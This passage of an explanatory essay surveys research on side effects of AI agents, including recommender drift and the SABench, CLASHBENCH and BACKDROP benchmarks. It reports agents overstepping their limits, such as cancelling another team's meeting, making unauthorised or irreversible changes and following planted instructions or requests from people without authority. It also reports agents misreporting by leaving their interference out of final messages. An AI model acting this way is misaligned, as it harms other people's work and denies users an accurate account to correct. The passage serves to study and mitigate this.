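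The danger is greater when actions that serve the agent's legitimate aim also tend to cause the harm. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content is also the content that would radicalise her. A system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still do it by choosing what interests her most. The delicate part therefore has to withstand the agent's actual behaviour, which may be far from random.

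Their own experiment shows this. They simulated recommendation systems that chose articles for ten types of user, whose tastes shifted towards whatever they saw. Every so often, copies of the most successful systems replaced the least successful ones. Removing the incentive to influence tastes had little effect on accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. It slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Even a system that recommended articles at random changed users' tastes somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing users the same topics.

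The draughty house is unstable in the same sense. The householder did not want to cause damp and gained nothing from it, so removing any incentive to cause it would have changed nothing. A penalty might have helped if it had been based partly on the condition of the walls.

Farquhar and colleagues think it is hard to prove that a system is stable, though a single example can prove that it is unstable. They expect stability to be a matter of degree, and more plausible for things that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political preferences. Designers also have to decide which parts of the world are delicate, which is partly an ethical question. They then have to estimate how those parts would develop by default. Experiments generally can't reveal that beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

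### What current agents do in an office

Recent tests of agents built on language models check whether the user authorised each change, which avoids having to define a bad side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of authorised changes. A program replays what the agent did and counts any change not on the list as a side effect, apart from minor bookkeeping such as marking a message as read after replying to it.

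Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They met the user's goal in 89.2% of them.

| Runs | Share with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|
| All runs | 15.2% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 38.8% |
| Unambiguous instructions | 8.4% |
| Runs that met the goal | 12.8% |
| Runs that met the goal, unambiguous instructions only | 4.1% |

When an instruction was ambiguous, the agent was supposed to ask a question first, so any change counted as unauthorised. The program also counted the goal of these tasks as met whatever the agent did. As a result, ambiguous tasks account for 192 of the 252 runs behind the 12.8% figure. 4.1% is a better estimate than 12.8% of how often an agent does what the user clearly asked for but also does something else.

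In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and added a comment to an internal ticket about the same fault. Some managers would welcome the comment, and SABench doesn't measure whether it did any harm. Three people independently judged 106 possible changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those.

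Agents caused side effects about twice as often when the item to be changed belonged to a series or thread (22.1%) or had related records in other tools (21.0%) as when it stood alone (9.4%). The published rates imply that nearly all of this difference comes from ambiguous instructions. For unambiguous tasks, the rate is between about 7% and 9% whether or not the records are linked. Links seem to matter mainly because they make it harder to notice that an instruction has more than one meaning.

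Task success is also a poor guide to side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal almost equally often (87.6% and 88.1% of runs), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

### When another task holds the resource

The two cooks could share an oven because they had a price for its time. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a resource has no price and somebody else is already using it. It contains 268 conflicts over resources such as disk space, locked files, graphics processors and meeting rooms. In each conflict, one task is already running when the agent receives a new task that needs the same resource. The agent can stop the existing task, but nobody has given it permission to do so.

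In 44.5% of runs across 17 models, agents finished the new task but the existing one failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% to 61.2%, depending on the model and the software that connected it to its tools. One agent that needed a room for a client meeting cancelled another team's recurring meeting and reported only that it had made the booking.

Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those runs they deliberately interfered with the existing task. A better model of side effects would not have prevented this, because the agents had already identified the effect but lacked a reason to give it weight.

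Xie and colleagues also examined runs in which an agent had deliberately interfered and succeeded. In 31.9% of them, the final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. They call this deceptive concealment, but an omission alone doesn't show an intention to deceive. The omission is still a practical problem, because users can't repair damage they don't know about.

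These rates are much higher than SABench's, partly because every case is designed to contain a conflict. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

### The same task in a less helpful world

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, kept the task fixed and changed its surroundings. Their benchmark, BACKDROP, starts from 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps and adds up to four hazards:

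- Someone with no authority over the task asks the agent to change it.
- A record contains a planted instruction.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- An action returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it took effect.

Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with all of them. Irreversible effects outside the scope of the task rose from 1.5% of runs to 20.0%. Attempts to change an app that the task didn't involve rose from 0.5% to 17.9%.

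Someone who tested these agents only in the clean world would have concluded that they almost never cause side effects. The agents' ranking also changed. GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth without hazards to first with them, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from joint third to eighth. The choice of agent therefore depends on the state of the world it will work in, and a comparison on one test bench may not hold elsewhere.

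The size of each effect depends on how Lia and Dipta built the hazard. Agents failed 3.6% of the tasks they could otherwise complete when planted instructions arrived by email, and 24.3% when they arrived by text message. Requests from people without authority over the task had the largest effect, although they contained no hidden instructions. Agents failed 42.2% of the tasks they could otherwise complete when faced with these requests, and followed them in 46.2% of the runs in which they read one.

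### Telling agents to be careful

Telling agents to avoid side effects helps, but not enough to be relied on. Even when Xie and colleagues told agents that they were in a shared environment and should avoid affecting existing work, the new task succeeded and the old one failed in 38.2% of runs. The agents recognised conflicts about as often as they did without the instructions, but were somewhat more likely to leave the decision to the user.

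*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested a stricter instruction on three models, using 115 of the riskier tasks. The agent had to stop and ask before changing anything the user hadn't named or sending anything outside the organisation. This is close to Harms's rule of asking whenever a step falls outside the normal range. The instruction cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Unauthorised changes still occurred in 5% to 12% of runs.

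An agent can ignore an instruction, so Xie and colleagues recommend controls that don't depend on its cooperation, such as narrower permissions, quotas and separate environments for separate tasks.
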